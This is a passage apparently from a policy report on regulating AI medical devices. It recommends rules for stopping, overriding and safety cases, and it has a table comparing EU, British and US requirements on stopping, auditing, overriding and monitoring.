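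No single type of rule is enough for a system that can seriously harm patients. For a system that advises on sepsis drugs, a design rule for the stop and a performance test for the override would deal with the main dangers, and a short safety case could explain why the tests cover the right hazards. A system that acts without a clinician's review should also have to go through stages. For software that drafts appointment letters, a design rule is probably enough.

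### The three jurisdictions compared

This table shows the general rules as of December 2026. The EU rules it lists on stopping, auditing and overriding take effect for most AI medical devices on 2 August 2028.

| | European Union | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Manufacturer provides a stop that ends in a safe state; hospital suspends a system it has reason to think is dangerous | No specific rule; NHS safety cases in England can cover it as a hazard | Binding rules for a few device types, such as automated insulin dosing |
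| Auditing | Manufacturer builds in automatic logs; both manufacturer and hospital keep those they control for at least six months | No specific rule on logs of individual cases | No general rule on logs of individual cases; change plans should deal with version control |
| Overriding | Manufacturer makes it possible; hospital assigns competent people with authority to do it | No specific rule; NHS safety cases in England can cover it | No general rule; some software escapes review if clinicians can check the basis of its advice |
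| Checks before deployment | Notified body assesses all but the lowest-risk devices | Approved body assesses higher-risk devices; in England, manufacturer and hospital each prepare a safety case | FDA reviews most higher-risk devices |
| Duties after deployment | Manufacturer monitors the device and reports incidents; from 2028, hospital monitors it too | Manufacturer monitors the device and reports incidents; in England, hospital keeps its safety case up to date | Manufacturer reports incidents; hospital reports deaths and serious injuries |
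| General pass mark for catching errors | None | None | None |
| Changes under way | MDR revision may replace the AI Act's direct duties | Government is exploring staged authorisation, with a timetable due by spring 2027 | Manufacturers can agree future updates with the FDA in advance |
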